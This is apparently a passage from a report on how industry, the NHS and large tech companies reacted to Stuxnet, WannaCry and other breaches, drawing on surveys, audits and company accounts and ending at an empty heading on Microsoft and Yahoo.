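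Baker thought some companies worried more but did little because they felt helpless. When a private company imagines an attack like Stuxnet, he told Serbu, "the response to that sense of helplessness is utter denial." He compared the situation to asking General Motors to run its own defenses against nuclear attack. If he was right, managers accepted that such an attack was possible but delayed acting because they believed only a government could stop it. Another survey from the same months suggests that they also gave such attacks low priority. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, asked energy companies and utilities about their security goals. Rashid reports that only 5% named preventing advanced persistent threats, the patient and skilled intruders of whom Stuxnet's makers were an extreme example, while minimizing downtime was the top goal.

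### Suppliers, standards and newly disclosed flaws

Brian Ahern, who ran the industrial security supplier Industrial Defender, told Automation World nearly two years after Stuxnet's discovery that it "did not have a significant impact on our business." He added that it had begun to change attitudes. Responsibility for security had moved from plant managers to senior executives, who were starting to treat it as a permanent program and allocate significant budgets. Ahern expected this shift to slow deployment. Suppliers have an incentive to report strong demand, so his admission is more credible than most of what the industry published about Stuxnet.

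Old equipment limited even the operators who wanted to improve security. Michael Peters, an adviser at the US energy regulator speaking in a personal capacity, told Serbu that some infrastructure equipment lasts 40 or 50 years. *Waking the sleeping giant*, a 2012 trade feature by Radcliff, quotes an executive at a control-security firm who said that very few of its customers could apply a manufacturer's patch without downtime. The executive added that for plants that handle steam or volatile chemicals, the most dangerous state is off and the second most dangerous is starting up again. A monthly patch schedule makes no sense at such plants, regardless of what their managers believe about attackers.

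The International Society of Automation maintains the ISA99 standards, on which the IEC bases its series for control-system security. On March 3, 2011, nearly eight months after Ulasen's post, the society announced a task group to find out whether a company that followed the standards would have withstood Stuxnet. Engineer Live reported that the group planned to finish by the middle of that year. In January 2012, 18 months after the discovery, Joel Langill, a security specialist in the group, told PI Process Instrumentation that the evaluation was still under way. The group's task was only to identify what might need changing.

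A security measure introduced soon after Stuxnet was not necessarily a response to it. From January 1, 2011, Shell required every supplier of its process control systems to meet a new security standard, but the users' association behind the standard had spent two years developing and piloting it, so the work began before Stuxnet became public. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security published a strategy that covered control systems in November 2011, but it had already issued one devoted to them in 2009, and a national strategy had called their security a priority in 2003. Stuxnet had a clearer effect on ICS-CERT's daily work. By March 2011, ICS-CERT had analyzed the code, briefed industry and issued advisories on how to detect it. In Europe, a 2011 policy paper mentioned Stuxnet, but ENISA found that none of the EU's policies on infrastructure protection dealt specifically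 with control systems.

The sharpest change came from vulnerability researchers, who disclosed many more control-system flaws. SecurityWeek's *ICS Flaw Disclosures at High Levels Since Stuxnet Attack* reports a count by the intelligence firm Recorded Future of control-system vulnerabilities in the US government's public database. Disclosures rose from fewer than a dozen a year before 2011 to nearly 50 in 2011 and more than 100 in 2012. Publicly available exploits rose from six in 2010 to more than 18 in 2014.

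Most of these flaws had been in the equipment for years, but more people were now looking for them. A few researchers could make a large difference. In March 2011, one published exploit code for 34 flaws in a single release. Counts also vary by source. Byres said that the Department of Homeland Security had handled 140 vulnerability reports in the year before the interview, far more than the database's total for 2011. Still, the upward trend is clear, and it affected operators who had done nothing. Plants that relied on obscurity for safety became easier to attack in 2011 and 2012 because researchers had updated their view of control systems faster than plant managers had.

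### Later surveys and who pays for them

Security companies kept funding surveys of this kind. ITPro's *Stuxnet-like attacks hit infrastructure providers* reported on a Symantec poll of more than 1,500 infrastructure providers. Over half believed that politically motivated attackers had targeted them, on average ten times in five years. Companies can rarely tell what an intruder wanted, so the poll measured their suspicions. Several years after *In the Dark*, the Aspen Institute and Intel Security, as McAfee was then called, surveyed infrastructure executives again. Most agreed that threats to their organizations were rising, yet they were highly confident in their existing security, according to Security Magazine's *New Survey Reveals Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Challenges*. In the same survey, 76% thought that a national defense force should respond if an attack damaged an infrastructure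 company, which is close to the attitude Baker had described.

The SANS Institute, a training organization, surveys the people who defend industrial systems. *A SANS 2021 Survey* (Bristow, 2021) carries the links of six companies that sell security or network products, including Dragos, Nozomi Networks and Tenable. Such sponsorship is more likely to affect the headlines and the questions, which tend to be about gaps that a product could fill, than to make the answers false. A more basic problem, whoever funds the survey, is that plants with nobody responsible for control-system security have nobody to answer it, so surveys of defenders miss the organizations whose threat models are most out of date.

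Physical changes are harder to overstate than attitudes, and the changes in connectivity increased exposure to attack. Testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security from FDD (2025), a Washington research institute, describes ports, airports and railroads that have added Internet-connected sensors and remote access to make monitoring cheaper, which gave attackers new ways in. The operators may have known the risk and accepted it for the savings. A questionnaire about their concern would not reveal that decision.

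### Whether a muted response was reasonable

Some specialists thought the alarm over Stuxnet was mistaken. Virus Bulletin's *Stux in a rut* (2011) compared the worm with developments that had changed security for everyone, such as viruses hidden in ordinary documents, which forced defenders to check data files as well as programs, and the rise of data theft for profit. By that standard, Stuxnet changed little for office networks. The argument is weaker for plants with centrifuges or turbines, where the worm did change what defenders had to check.

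The political scientist Jon Lindsay made the fullest case in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013). He argued that Stuxnet was evidence against the popular view that the Internet favors weak attackers, that offense keeps getting easier and that anonymity makes deterrence useless. In his view, turning code into a weapon that damages machinery was so complex that it mainly added a little to the power of states that were already strong, and such states use these weapons where deterrence is working and they want to avoid open war. This is reassuring for a water company in a country that nobody wants to coerce. Baker made a similar point to SC Media, saying that countries could also bomb each other but refrain because it is not in their interest. Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, has since argued that past cyber operations look messier and less successful than news coverage suggested,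 according to Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*.

Suppose a hypothetical plant puts the yearly chance of successful sabotage at 1 in 1,000 and the damage at $100 million, an expected loss of $100,000 a year. A new control system that costs $3 million and lasts 15 years works out to $200,000 a year, so it isn't worth buying for security alone even if it stops every attack. Checking USB sticks and watching network traffic for $20,000 a year is worth it if that cuts the chance by a third, which saves about $33,000 a year. If the yearly chance were 1 in 250, the new system would be worth buying if it prevented more than half of attacks. Lindsay's argument therefore justifies keeping old equipment as long as the low estimate holds, but it doesn't justify going without network monitoring, as 75% of respondents did.

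The low estimate held up fairly well for some years. In its 2015 report, Recorded Future could name few damaging attacks on control systems besides Stuxnet, chiefly one on a German steel mill in 2014. It reasoned that states saw such attacks as close to war and that criminals saw little money in them. There were also false alarms. In *Common Analyst Mistakes and Claims of Energy Company Targeting Malware*, Robert M. Lee traced a burst of headlines about Stuxnet-like code aimed at power companies to bold claims by the security vendor SentinelOne. An operator who bought new defenses after each such story would have wasted a good deal of money.

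Attackers infiltrated the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to customers in December 2015, according to IBM's *Mind the utilities cybersecurity gap*. McKinsey's *Critical infrastructure companies and the global cybersecurity threat* reports that in 2017 attackers reached the control system of a Middle Eastern petrochemical plant and tried to trigger an explosion. It also describes footholds that intruders had established in European and American electricity companies, apparently for later use. These cases were few and needed skill and patience, which fits Lindsay's account, but they weaken the idea that only a plant like Natanz had to worry.

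In Metacast's *OT Under Threat*, Lee, who heads Dragos, says attacks on industrial systems are rare but have severe consequences, and worries about what would happen if they stopped being rare. The worry comes from PipeDream, a set of tools Lee regards as the first industrial malware that attackers can reuse across industries, on equipment from drone motors to gas turbines. Stuxnet's makers had to build for one plant. If the same tools work on many plants, the cost per target falls, and Lindsay argues that cost was the main thing protecting an ordinary plant.

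Motive has shifted too. Baker said in 2011 that extortion was the only obvious reason to attack a utility's controls, and that a criminal group would have to be brave to hold a whole city hostage. The ransomware attack on the American fuel pipeline came ten years later. Some weaknesses have changed less. In the survey after Stuxnet, 44% of the executives said their companies required only a username and password to log on at the site, and in 2025 WaterISAC still described weak passwords as a way into a water utility.

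## The WannaCry investigation and the leak of NSA tools

The surveys conducted after Stuxnet relied on executives' descriptions of their own companies, which nobody could check. After the WannaCry ransomware hit England's National Health Service (NHS) in May 2017, government auditors had letters, security alerts and inspection results to work from, most of them dated. These records make it possible to trace one jump in attacker capability from the agency that lost its tools to the hospitals harmed as a result.

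### From the leak to the attack

The Shadow Brokers, whom nobody has publicly identified, first appeared on August 13, 2016, when they published NSA tools for breaking into firewalls and offered to auction more. In January 2017 they advertised a collection of Windows tools. On March 14 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows file sharing. A month later the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, the NSA's exploit for that flaw, and on May 12 WannaCry used it to spread between computers without anyone having to open an email.

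| Date | Event | Days before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| August 13, 2016 | First Shadow Brokers release | 272 |
| March 14, 2017 | Microsoft's patch | 59 |
| March 17, 2017 | First alert to NHS organizations | 56 |
| April 14, 2017 | Publication of EternalBlue | 28 |
| April 28, 2017 | Second alert to NHS organizations | 14 |
| May 12, 2017 | WannaCry | 0 |

The alert dates come from the auditors. The government's own review, *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (Smart, 2018), gives March 16 and April 25 instead. William Smart, who wrote it, was chief information officer for health and social care in England. He says the second alert went out one day after BT, which ran the NHS network, passed on intelligence about a specific threat.

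A hospital that installed every patch within a month would have been safe, because WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch. The attack did not disprove the assumption behind monthly patching, but the margin was thin. Anyone who waited for proof that the flaw was dangerous had only 28 days to install the patch after EternalBlue became public.

By Europol's count, WannaCry infected more than 230,000 computers in at least 150 countries within a day. That evening a security researcher activated its built-in kill switch, which stopped it from locking more machines. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea, so WannaCry is a case of one state, rather than ordinary criminals, using another state's exploit. Six weeks after WannaCry, the NotPetya attack also used EternalBlue.

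### The agency that lost the tools

An intelligence agency that finds a software flaw can tell the maker or keep the flaw for its own use. An agency that keeps it assumes that no adversary will find the same flaw and that nobody will steal the exploit. American officials called the first assumption "nobody but us." It may have held for a long time for EternalBlue, but the second assumption failed when the exploit was stolen. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and had warned Microsoft after learning of the theft.

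If that account is right, the NSA had EternalBlue before Microsoft ended support for Windows XP in April 2014. If the NSA had disclosed the flaw before then, XP users would have received a free patch through regular updates. Instead, Microsoft released a patch to all XP users only after WannaCry struck.

The public record doesn't establish when the NSA realized that EternalBlue was among the stolen tools, or how long it took to decide to warn Microsoft. The agency had public evidence of a theft from August 2016, seven months before Microsoft released its patch. Microsoft spent part of that time writing and testing the patch, and it also postponed its regular February release.

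The US government had a procedure for these choices. WordDisk's *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, an encyclopedia entry, dates the procedure's development to 2008 and 2009. The policy was secret until the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained a redacted copy through a freedom-of-information request. That document, *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015), covers industrial control systems as well as ordinary software and calls for quick decisions after full consultation.

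On November 15, 2017, six months after WannaCry, the White House published a new version of its policy on disclosing security flaws, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). The Washington Times (2017) connected its release to concern over the lost hacking tools. Under the policy, agencies disclose a newly discovered flaw unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it. A board with members from several departments decides, and each year it must reconsider every flaw it has kept secret. Reviewers must also consider how likely attackers are to discover or acquire knowledge of the flaw, and "acquire" covers theft.

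The yearly review is the part of the policy most relevant to a case like EternalBlue. An agency that kept a flaw in 2012 because it trusted its own secrecy would have had to defend that decision again after the Shadow Brokers appeared. The change was still limited. The policy exempts some flaws, such as those covered by agreements with foreign partners, and the NSA provides the board's secretariat. The policy also regulates what agencies do with their knowledge of flaws, not how well they guard their exploits. In a statement about the process, US officials warned that unauthorized disclosures "damage both our reputation and our ability to carry out intelligence missions." That warning describes harm to the government, but much of the harm in May 2017 fell on hospital patients in another country.

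### What auditors found in the NHS

The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for the UK Parliament, found in its *Investigation* (2018) that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and other services. It infected 34 of them and locked staff out of devices. The other 46 mostly escaped infection, but some had shut down email and other systems as a precaution, and some depended on data from an infected neighboring trust. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices. The first edition, published in October 2017, counted 81 disrupted trusts, 37 of them infected. The National Audit Office published the corrected figures in April 2018, after four trusts challenged how it had classified them.

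NHS England, which coordinated the response, identified 6,912 canceled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,500, including at least 139 for patients urgently referred for possible cancer. Five hospitals sent emergency patients elsewhere. No NHS organization reported harm to a patient, and none paid the ransom.

Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had patched in March, but early discussion of the attack focused on Windows XP. About 5% of NHS devices still ran XP on the day of the attack, though officials had warned about it for years. The NHS offered trusts a free upgrade in 2010, and in 2014 the health department and the Cabinet Office wrote to trusts that they needed "robust plans" to leave XP by April 2015.

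The health service had also received broader warnings. In September 2015 the health secretary asked the National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on patient data, and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, to review data security. Both reported in July 2016 that cyberattacks could cut doctors off from patient records, and they recommended that every organization show that it was taking action. Three months later ransomware disrupted a trust in northern Lincolnshire for four days, and the trust canceled 2,800 appointments.

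NHS Digital, the service's technology agency, inspected trusts that volunteered. By May 12, the day of the attack, it had assessed 88 of the 236 trusts, and none had passed. It could recommend repairs but could not order them. The department also had no formal way to find out whether trusts had acted on security alerts. Officials created one that day, asking every trust to confirm by midnight that it had installed the patch or was dealing with an infection.

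### Which lag each failure belongs to

| Failure | Who was late | Lag | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows XP still in use | Trusts and equipment suppliers | Implementation | 25 months past the April 2015 deadline |
| No formal response to the July 2016 warnings | Health department | Decision | 12 months |
| No check on whether trusts acted on alerts | Health department and NHS Digital | Decision | 19 months after the alert service began |
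| National response plan untested at local level | Health department and NHS bodies | Implementation | First rehearsal seven months after the attack |
| Windows 7 machines without the March patch | Trusts | Mixed | 56 days after the first alert |

The 12 months in the second row may overstate the delay. According to Smart's timeline, in November 2016, four months after the warnings, the NHS published a standard contract that required trusts to implement the data guardian's recommendations. The contract took effect on April 1, 2017, six weeks before WannaCry. Officials had therefore made part of the decision fairly promptly, and the response published in July 2017 completed a process they had already begun.

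The untested plan delayed the response by hours that day. NHS England's emergency team heard of the attack at 1:06 p.m. but did not decide until 6:45 p.m. that it would lead the response. In the meantime, trusts reported infections to several bodies, including the local police. Many trusts had lost email or turned it off, so staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones.

The failure to install the Windows 7 patch did the most damage and is the hardest failure to classify. Some of the evidence suggests that trusts didn't recognize the risk. NHS Digital concluded that they generally hadn't identified cybersecurity as a risk to patients and tended to overestimate their readiness. It attributed this to a lack of understanding rather than neglect. The organizations that followed NHS Digital's advice were mostly those that already had fairly mature security.

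Smart also found evidence that managers knew what the patch was for and chose to delay it. More than half of local NHS organizations said they had not patched systems when required because they worried about the effect of downtime on clinical services. Managers also had many warnings to sort through, since NHS Digital issued 39 alerts between March and May 2017, or roughly three a week.

Suppose, for illustration, that installing a patch forces a trust to postpone 50 appointments. WannaCry caused an average of about 240 cancellations at each disrupted trust, by the higher estimate. Counting only appointments, the patch is worth installing if it lowers the chance of such an attack by more than about 20 percentage points. Few of the 39 alerts could have met that threshold. If technicians can patch in stages overnight and postpone only five appointments, the threshold falls to about 2 points.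 The case for patching therefore depended heavily on how well a trust organized its maintenance. Smart recommended that each board give one executive director the authority to order maintenance.

The speed of the repairs suggests that installation took up little of the 56 days. By May 17, five days after the attack, engineers had rebuilt and patched 95% of the infected doctors' practices. But conditions were unusual. NHS Digital sent 54 staff to hospitals, many people worked through the weekend, and taking a system offline to patch it caused no further disruption when WannaCry had already disabled it.

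Some medical equipment was hard to patch because MRI scanners and blood-testing machines could have Windows XP built in, and only the supplier could update them. NHS England and NHS Digital said that suppliers' support was often poor. WannaCry infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1% of the total, and trusts disconnected others to protect them. Trusts could have isolated these machines from the rest of the network beforehand, as plant operators can do with old controllers, but staff would then have had to carry some results by hand.

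### Trusts that escaped

The most useful comparison would have been between trusts that installed the patch in time and trusts that didn't. Neither the department nor NHS Digital had been recording which trusts had patched, so the auditors could compare only infected trusts with uninfected ones.

A trust that had not patched could still have kept WannaCry out with a properly managed firewall, according to the National Audit Office. Timing may also have protected some trusts. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the North or in the Midlands and East, and NHS England believed that those regions suffered more because WannaCry reached them early in the day, before the kill switch was activated. Another 21 trusts had computers that tried to contact the kill switch's web address. Some of these trusts may have caught WannaCry after it had become harmless, but their own security staff may also have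 been testing the address.

Smart writes that none of the 80 affected organizations had applied the patch, but the audit finding cited in support covers only the infected organizations, all of which had unpatched or unsupported systems. Some of the 46 trusts that reported disruption without infection may have patched and shut down their email anyway, and others may have patched but relied on a neighboring trust's records.

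The comparisons available to the auditors gave weak results. The Care Quality Commission had rated leadership inadequate at four of the infected trusts, or 12%, against 7% of other trusts. That is a difference of one or two trusts, and the inspectors had not been assessing cybersecurity. Size mattered more, with 23 of the 34 infected trusts employing more staff than the median trust, when 17 would be expected if size made no difference. Larger trusts had often inherited mismatched systems through mergers, and WannaCry spread most easily through big networks. A large trust may therefore have been no slower to patch than a small one and just have had more machines that it could miss.

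The inspections don't distinguish infected trusts from the others either. All 88 inspected trusts failed, and at least 54 of them escaped infection, since only 34 trusts were infected. The results may have been a fair warning, but they can't identify which trusts were most at risk. The inspected trusts had volunteered, so they may also have differed from the 148 that NHS Digital had not inspected.

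Previous attacks might have prompted trusts to prepare, as Gordon and colleagues found in companies after large breaches. The audit names four trusts that malware had affected before WannaCry, and WannaCry infected three of them: Northern Lincolnshire and Goole; neighboring United Lincolnshire, which shared some of its systems; and Barts Health in London, which was attacked in January 2017. The fourth, Royal Cornwall, had an infection before 2016 and fought off several attempts in 2016, but it appears on neither list of affected trusts. This suggests that trusts learned little from earlier attacks, but the sample is small, and the attacks in Lincolnshire and London were only four to seven months old, which left little time to replace equipment.

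The auditors visited four trusts. WannaCry had infected two and disrupted a third, and only the Royal Marsden, a specialist cancer hospital, was listed as neither. Their report does not explain what the Royal Marsden did differently. That omission makes sense in an inquiry into what went wrong, but it means that the explanations offered for the failure, such as fear of downtime, overconfidence and old equipment, have never been tested by comparison with trusts that escaped. Trusts that patched in March may have had the same fears and the same old equipment. If they did, something else made the difference, perhaps a single technician who read the alert and had permission to act on it.

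### The NHS after the attack

Officials made decisions faster after the attack than before it. Within weeks they redirected £21 million to major trauma centers and ambulance trusts, and they later allocated £25 million to organizations that admitted they had not acted on serious alerts. From October 2017 the NHS required trusts to confirm within 48 hours that they had a plan for each of the most serious alerts, although a trust could have a plan without having installed the patch.

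Smart's review of February 2018 made 22 recommendations, including that every NHS organization should have a plan to meet a government-backed security standard, Cyber Essentials Plus, by June 2021, and that NHS Digital should eventually be able to cut an organization off from the network to contain a virus. The NHS had not funded all the improvements it had decided on. The review identified an initial £150 million for the three years from 2018, bringing the total with earlier sums to £196 million. According to the news site Digital Health, an NHS committee estimated that a single recommendation would cost about £1 billion.

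The Public Accounts Committee, Parliament's spending watchdog, published *Cyber-attack on the NHS* on April 18, 2018. BBC News' *NHS ransomware attack response criticised* reported that the committee found it "alarming" that the 22 recommended measures were not yet in place. This was harsh, since the recommendations were 11 weeks old and some had deadlines years away, but 11 months had passed since the attack. According to Wired-GOV's *Faster action needed on lessons of WannaCry attack* (2018), the committee set a June deadline for an update on costed plans and said the NHS had been lucky that the attack came on a Friday afternoon in summer. In a later progress update, the UK government's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care*, the department reported that every action in its 2017 plan was either delivered or in progress, which means only that work on all of them had started.

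The National Audit Office published a wider audit, *Government cyber resilience*, in January 2025. It covered central departments and their agencies but not the NHS, as Computer Weekly noted, so it can't show whether hospitals improved. It does show that weaknesses like those of 2017 existed elsewhere in government. Until April 2023 the government had relied on departments to assess themselves, and on that basis it estimated that 25% of organizations met its minimum standards. When independent reviewers examined 58 critical systems, they found that basic controls, including monitoring and plans for responding to an attack, were at low levels of maturity. The National Audit Office concluded that resilience was lower than the government had previously estimated and that the government would miss its target of securing critical functions by 2025.

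Departments also reported at least 228 outdated systems in March 2024, and 120 of them had no fully funded plan for repair or replacement. Ministers allocated £1.3 billion for security and old technology in 2021, but some departments later cut their security programs to pay for other things. In this report's terms, those departments recognized the threat, decided to act and then partly reversed the decision.

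In June 2024 attackers hit a company that ran pathology services for hospitals in south-east London. Two NHS trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 procedures, together more than half the estimate for all of England during WannaCry. Patching the trusts' own computers would not have prevented this. Smart had recommended in 2018 that trusts identify the outside services they depended on and plan for losing them, so the official threat model already included this kind of attack. The audit did not examine whether the two trusts had followed the advice.

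Old systems remain common. *Rewiring the state* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, June 2026), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, found outdated and insecure technology across the public sector. *DHSC 2024-25 Overview* (National Audit Office, January 2026) listed cybersecurity among the health department's main risks. The clearest change is in what central government knows about security in the NHS. A health minister told Parliament in May 2026 that every organization with access to NHS patient data must now give a yearly assurance about its security (Department of Health and Social Care, *NHS*, 2026). In September 2024 this yearly process began to use the National Cyber Security Centre's assessment framework, which central government had adopted 17 months earlier after finding that it learned too little from departments' own assessments.

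## Companies that rebuilt their defences after an attack

Unlike NHS Digital, a company's leadership can usually order a change across the whole organization. Microsoft, Google and Yahoo each gave up a basic security assumption between 2001 and 2014. Their managers and engineers have since described the changes in papers, interviews and public statements.

### Microsoft's security push

Microsoft competed by adding features and dealt with security flaws largely by issuing patches after someone found them. In effect, it assumed that customers would patch quickly enough to keep the damage small. In 2001 the worms Code Red and Nimda spread through computers running its web server. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the engineer Michael Howard recalls that the worms led some customers to reconsider using that server.

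Microsoft already had a small team, the Secure Windows Initiative, that had been helping product groups find security flaws since early 2000, but Howard says its approach could not scale. Late in 2001 the group building .NET, the company's new programming platform, stopped other work to search for flaws. Steve Lipner, the company's director of security assurance, says in Stevenson's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that the security staff then drew up a similar plan for Windows, which senior managers approved in December. Howard also spent two hours that month explaining security flaws to Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman.

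The decision about Windows came before Gates's memo of January 15, 2002, which extended the same priority to the whole company. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the full text. When a new feature competes with a security fix, Gates wrote, "we need to choose security." In *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, the analyst Michael Cherry (2002) counted this as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year. He thought it was more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the top of the company.

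In the last week of January, about four people trained 8,500 Windows staff. On February 1 they all stopped work on features. They began with threat models, then reviewed code and attacked their own product. A named developer had to sign off every file in Windows. They gave top priority to sample code, which is not part of the running system, because outside programmers copy it into their own products. By the end of March they had a list of design changes and returned to the normal schedule to make them. Thurrott's *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security* (2002) puts the halt at 10 to 12 weeks.

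Lipner said in Redmondmag's *Microsoft Exec* (2002) that the push took 1,400 to 1,500 work years, which matches 8,500 people working for two months. A finance executive put the cost at about $100 million, or roughly $70,000 per work year, which Lipner thought was too low. MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, cited a $200 million investment when he launched Windows Server 2003, the first version to benefit fully from the push.

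Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) advised readers to judge Microsoft by its results, and Microsoft later published some. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) compared the security bulletins, the notices that accompany patches, issued in the first year after the releases of Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003. Windows 2000 had 62 and Windows Server 2003 had 24, according to *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005). The new web server needed only one bulletin in two years, for a component that Microsoft had left switched off by default. Across all products, bulletins fell from 72 in 2002 to 45 in 2004.

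These figures are encouraging but weak evidence. One bulletin can cover several flaws, and Microsoft moved to a monthly patch schedule in 2003, which may have led it to combine fixes. Lipner and Howard themselves said it was too early for firm conclusions. The push also missed important flaws, including one in Windows Server 2003 and older versions that the Blaster worm exploited in August 2003.

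Microsoft could not repeat a two-month halt for every product, so it made the security work permanent. Its senior leaders authorized the Security Development Lifecycle in about 2004, according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. Product teams had to write threat models during design and pass a final review by a separate security team. By March 2005 the process was becoming mandatory for software that handled personal data, ran in organizations or connected to a network. Howard told Naraine that this covered about 90% of products.

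### Google's internal network

Companies have traditionally put a firewall around their network and trusted the computers inside it. *BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014) explains that an attacker who gets past the firewall can reach the company's internal systems fairly easily. Google's defences worked this way too. In a speech explaining what Google had got wrong, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, described them as "crunchy on the outside, chewy in the middle" (Walker, 2022).

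Google detected intruders in mid-December 2009, according to the extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *A new approach to China*. It disclosed the attack on January 12, 2010, and said that it came from China and had also hit more than twenty other American companies (Google, 2010). Walker says the intruders stole intellectual property.

Google began work on the replacement, called BeyondCorp, in 2010 (Saltonstall, 2017, *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN*). BeyondCorp trusts a connection from Google's own offices no more than one from a café. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) explains how the system decides whom to let in. An inventory gathers about three million updates a day on the company's devices. Software uses them to give each device a level of trust, which falls if, for example, the device lacks a critical patch. Each internal service sets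 the minimum level it requires, and a gateway checks both the device and the user before it lets a request through.

The slow part of Google's rebuild was moving tens of thousands of employees. Peck, Beyer and colleagues (2017), in *Migrating to BeyondCorp*, report that Google built a new, restricted network and moved devices onto it, because tightening the old one service by service would have put productivity at greater risk. Software on each computer first recorded which of its connections the new network would block, and the computer could move if there were none. Google moved more than half of the devices this way within a year, but only after years of preparation. A director responsible for policy led the team, and Peck and colleagues treat top management's support as a precondition.

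Google has published figures on the disruption BeyondCorp caused but none on security. BeyondCorp's share of support requests fell from 0.8% to 0.3%, and it caused 30% fewer support issues than similar internal changes. Osborn and colleagues write only that they "believe" it substantially improved security. To judge that claim, an outsider would want to know how far intruders got before and after the change. Saltonstall still called BeyondCorp a work in progress in June 2017, so it has no clear completion date.

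Google has since revised its assumptions again. Valente and Zalewski (2026) write in *Beyond Zero* that BeyondCorp assumed human users working at human speed and drew the boundary of trust around whole applications. In their example, an AI agent that may read sales reports asks for a confidential strategy document, and BeyondCorp lets it through because the agent and the employee directing it both have valid credentials. The new design also checks whether the document is relevant to that employee's work. They attribute the change to the spread of AI agents inside companies, the growth in data and attackers' use of AI, and cite no new breach of Google. Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) report in *Going Beyond Zero*, without giving numbers, that early deployments detect abuse better.

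### Encrypting the links between data centers

Google and Yahoo copied users' data between their data centers over private fiber-optic lines, much of it unencrypted. At the end of October 2013, the Washington Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart were tapping those lines, citing documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. The program, called MUSCULAR, had at one point supplied nearly a third of the daily intake of the NSA's main analysis database, according to Reason's *Google Starts Encrypting Traffic Between Data Centers*.

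Network engineers disagreed about whether Google and Yahoo had misjudged the threat. In the NANOG mailing-list discussion *latest Snowden docs show NSA intercepts all Google and Yahoo DC-to-DC traffic*, one suggested that both companies had assumed private lines were safe. Another found this hard to believe, since engineers had known for a very long time that fiber can be tapped, and thought the companies had made a business decision. If the second engineer was right, the companies recognized the threat long before they acted on it.

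Google's record fits the second view better. Press Herald's *Google considers encryption arms race against snooping* (2013) reported in September, before the story about the tapped lines, that Google had approved the encryption in 2012. Google sped up the work in June 2013, after the first Snowden leaks, which concerned a different program, PRISM, that obtained data from companies under legal authority. By November, Google's security staff were saying that the traffic was encrypted, according to Techdirt's *Pissed Off Google Security Guys Issue FU To NSA*. The leaks therefore seem to have sped up Google's implementation but to have had little to do with its recognition of the threat.

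Yahoo started later. Its chief executive, Marissa Mayer, announced on November 18, 2013, that the company would encrypt all data moving between its data centers by the end of the first quarter of 2014 (Data Center Knowledge, *Yahoo Will Encrypt All Data Moving Between its Data Centers*; Reason, *Yahoo Joins Tech Outfits Encrypting Data*, 2013). Alex Stamos, four weeks into his job as chief information security officer, wrote in *Status Update* that all traffic between Yahoo's data centers was encrypted as of March 31, the last day of the quarter.

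Outside evidence of what encryption achieves is rare, but there is some on one NSA slide. Soltani (2014), in *Security at the Mercy of Advertising*, reports that the agency was collecting 444,743 addresses from Yahoo, 105,068 from Hotmail and 33,697 from Gmail. He attributes Yahoo's total, 13 times Gmail's, to its failure to encrypt webmail by default. The figures concern the connection between users and Yahoo rather than the lines between data centers, and differences in how many people used each service must explain some of the gap. Nobody has published a slide from after Yahoo changed its encryption. The Electronic Frontier Foundation kept a public chart of which companies encrypted what, but it gave Yahoo full marks based on the company's own announcement.

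### Explaining the speed of each change

| Change | From evidence to decision | From decision to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Windows push | 5 months (Code Red, July 2001, to December 2001) | 16 months, to the launch of Windows Server 2003 |
| Google's BeyondCorp | About a year at most (December 2009 to 2010) | More than 6 years, and unfinished in June 2017 |
| Google's encrypted links | Unknown | 1 to 2 years (2012 to November 2013) |
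| Yahoo's encrypted links | 19 days after the press report | 133 days |

One explanation for these changes is that the companies suffered direct harm, had one person who could decide, controlled their own software and could afford the cost. Direct harm fits the cases least well. Google lost its own property in 2009, but the worms mainly hurt Microsoft's customers. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) cites an estimate that the worms cost more than $250 billion between 1999 and 2004. Microsoft itself risked losing customers. In 2013, Google and Yahoo suffered harm to their reputations.

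Control of software is the better-supported explanation because it also accounts for differences in speed within one company. Google's in-house tools moved to BeyondCorp easily because most ran in a web browser. Programs from other suppliers caused the long delays, especially design software that depended on shared file storage. Yahoo could finish in 133 days partly because encrypting a line between two of its own buildings required no changes by employees or users, whereas BeyondCorp changed how every employee connected.

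Money mattered, but it didn't set these companies apart from other large firms. Even $200 million was less than 1% of Microsoft's 2002 revenue of about $28 billion. Stopping feature work on the company's main product was probably harder than paying for it, and required someone with authority over every team that wanted to ship on time.

### Microsoft and Yahoo after the changes

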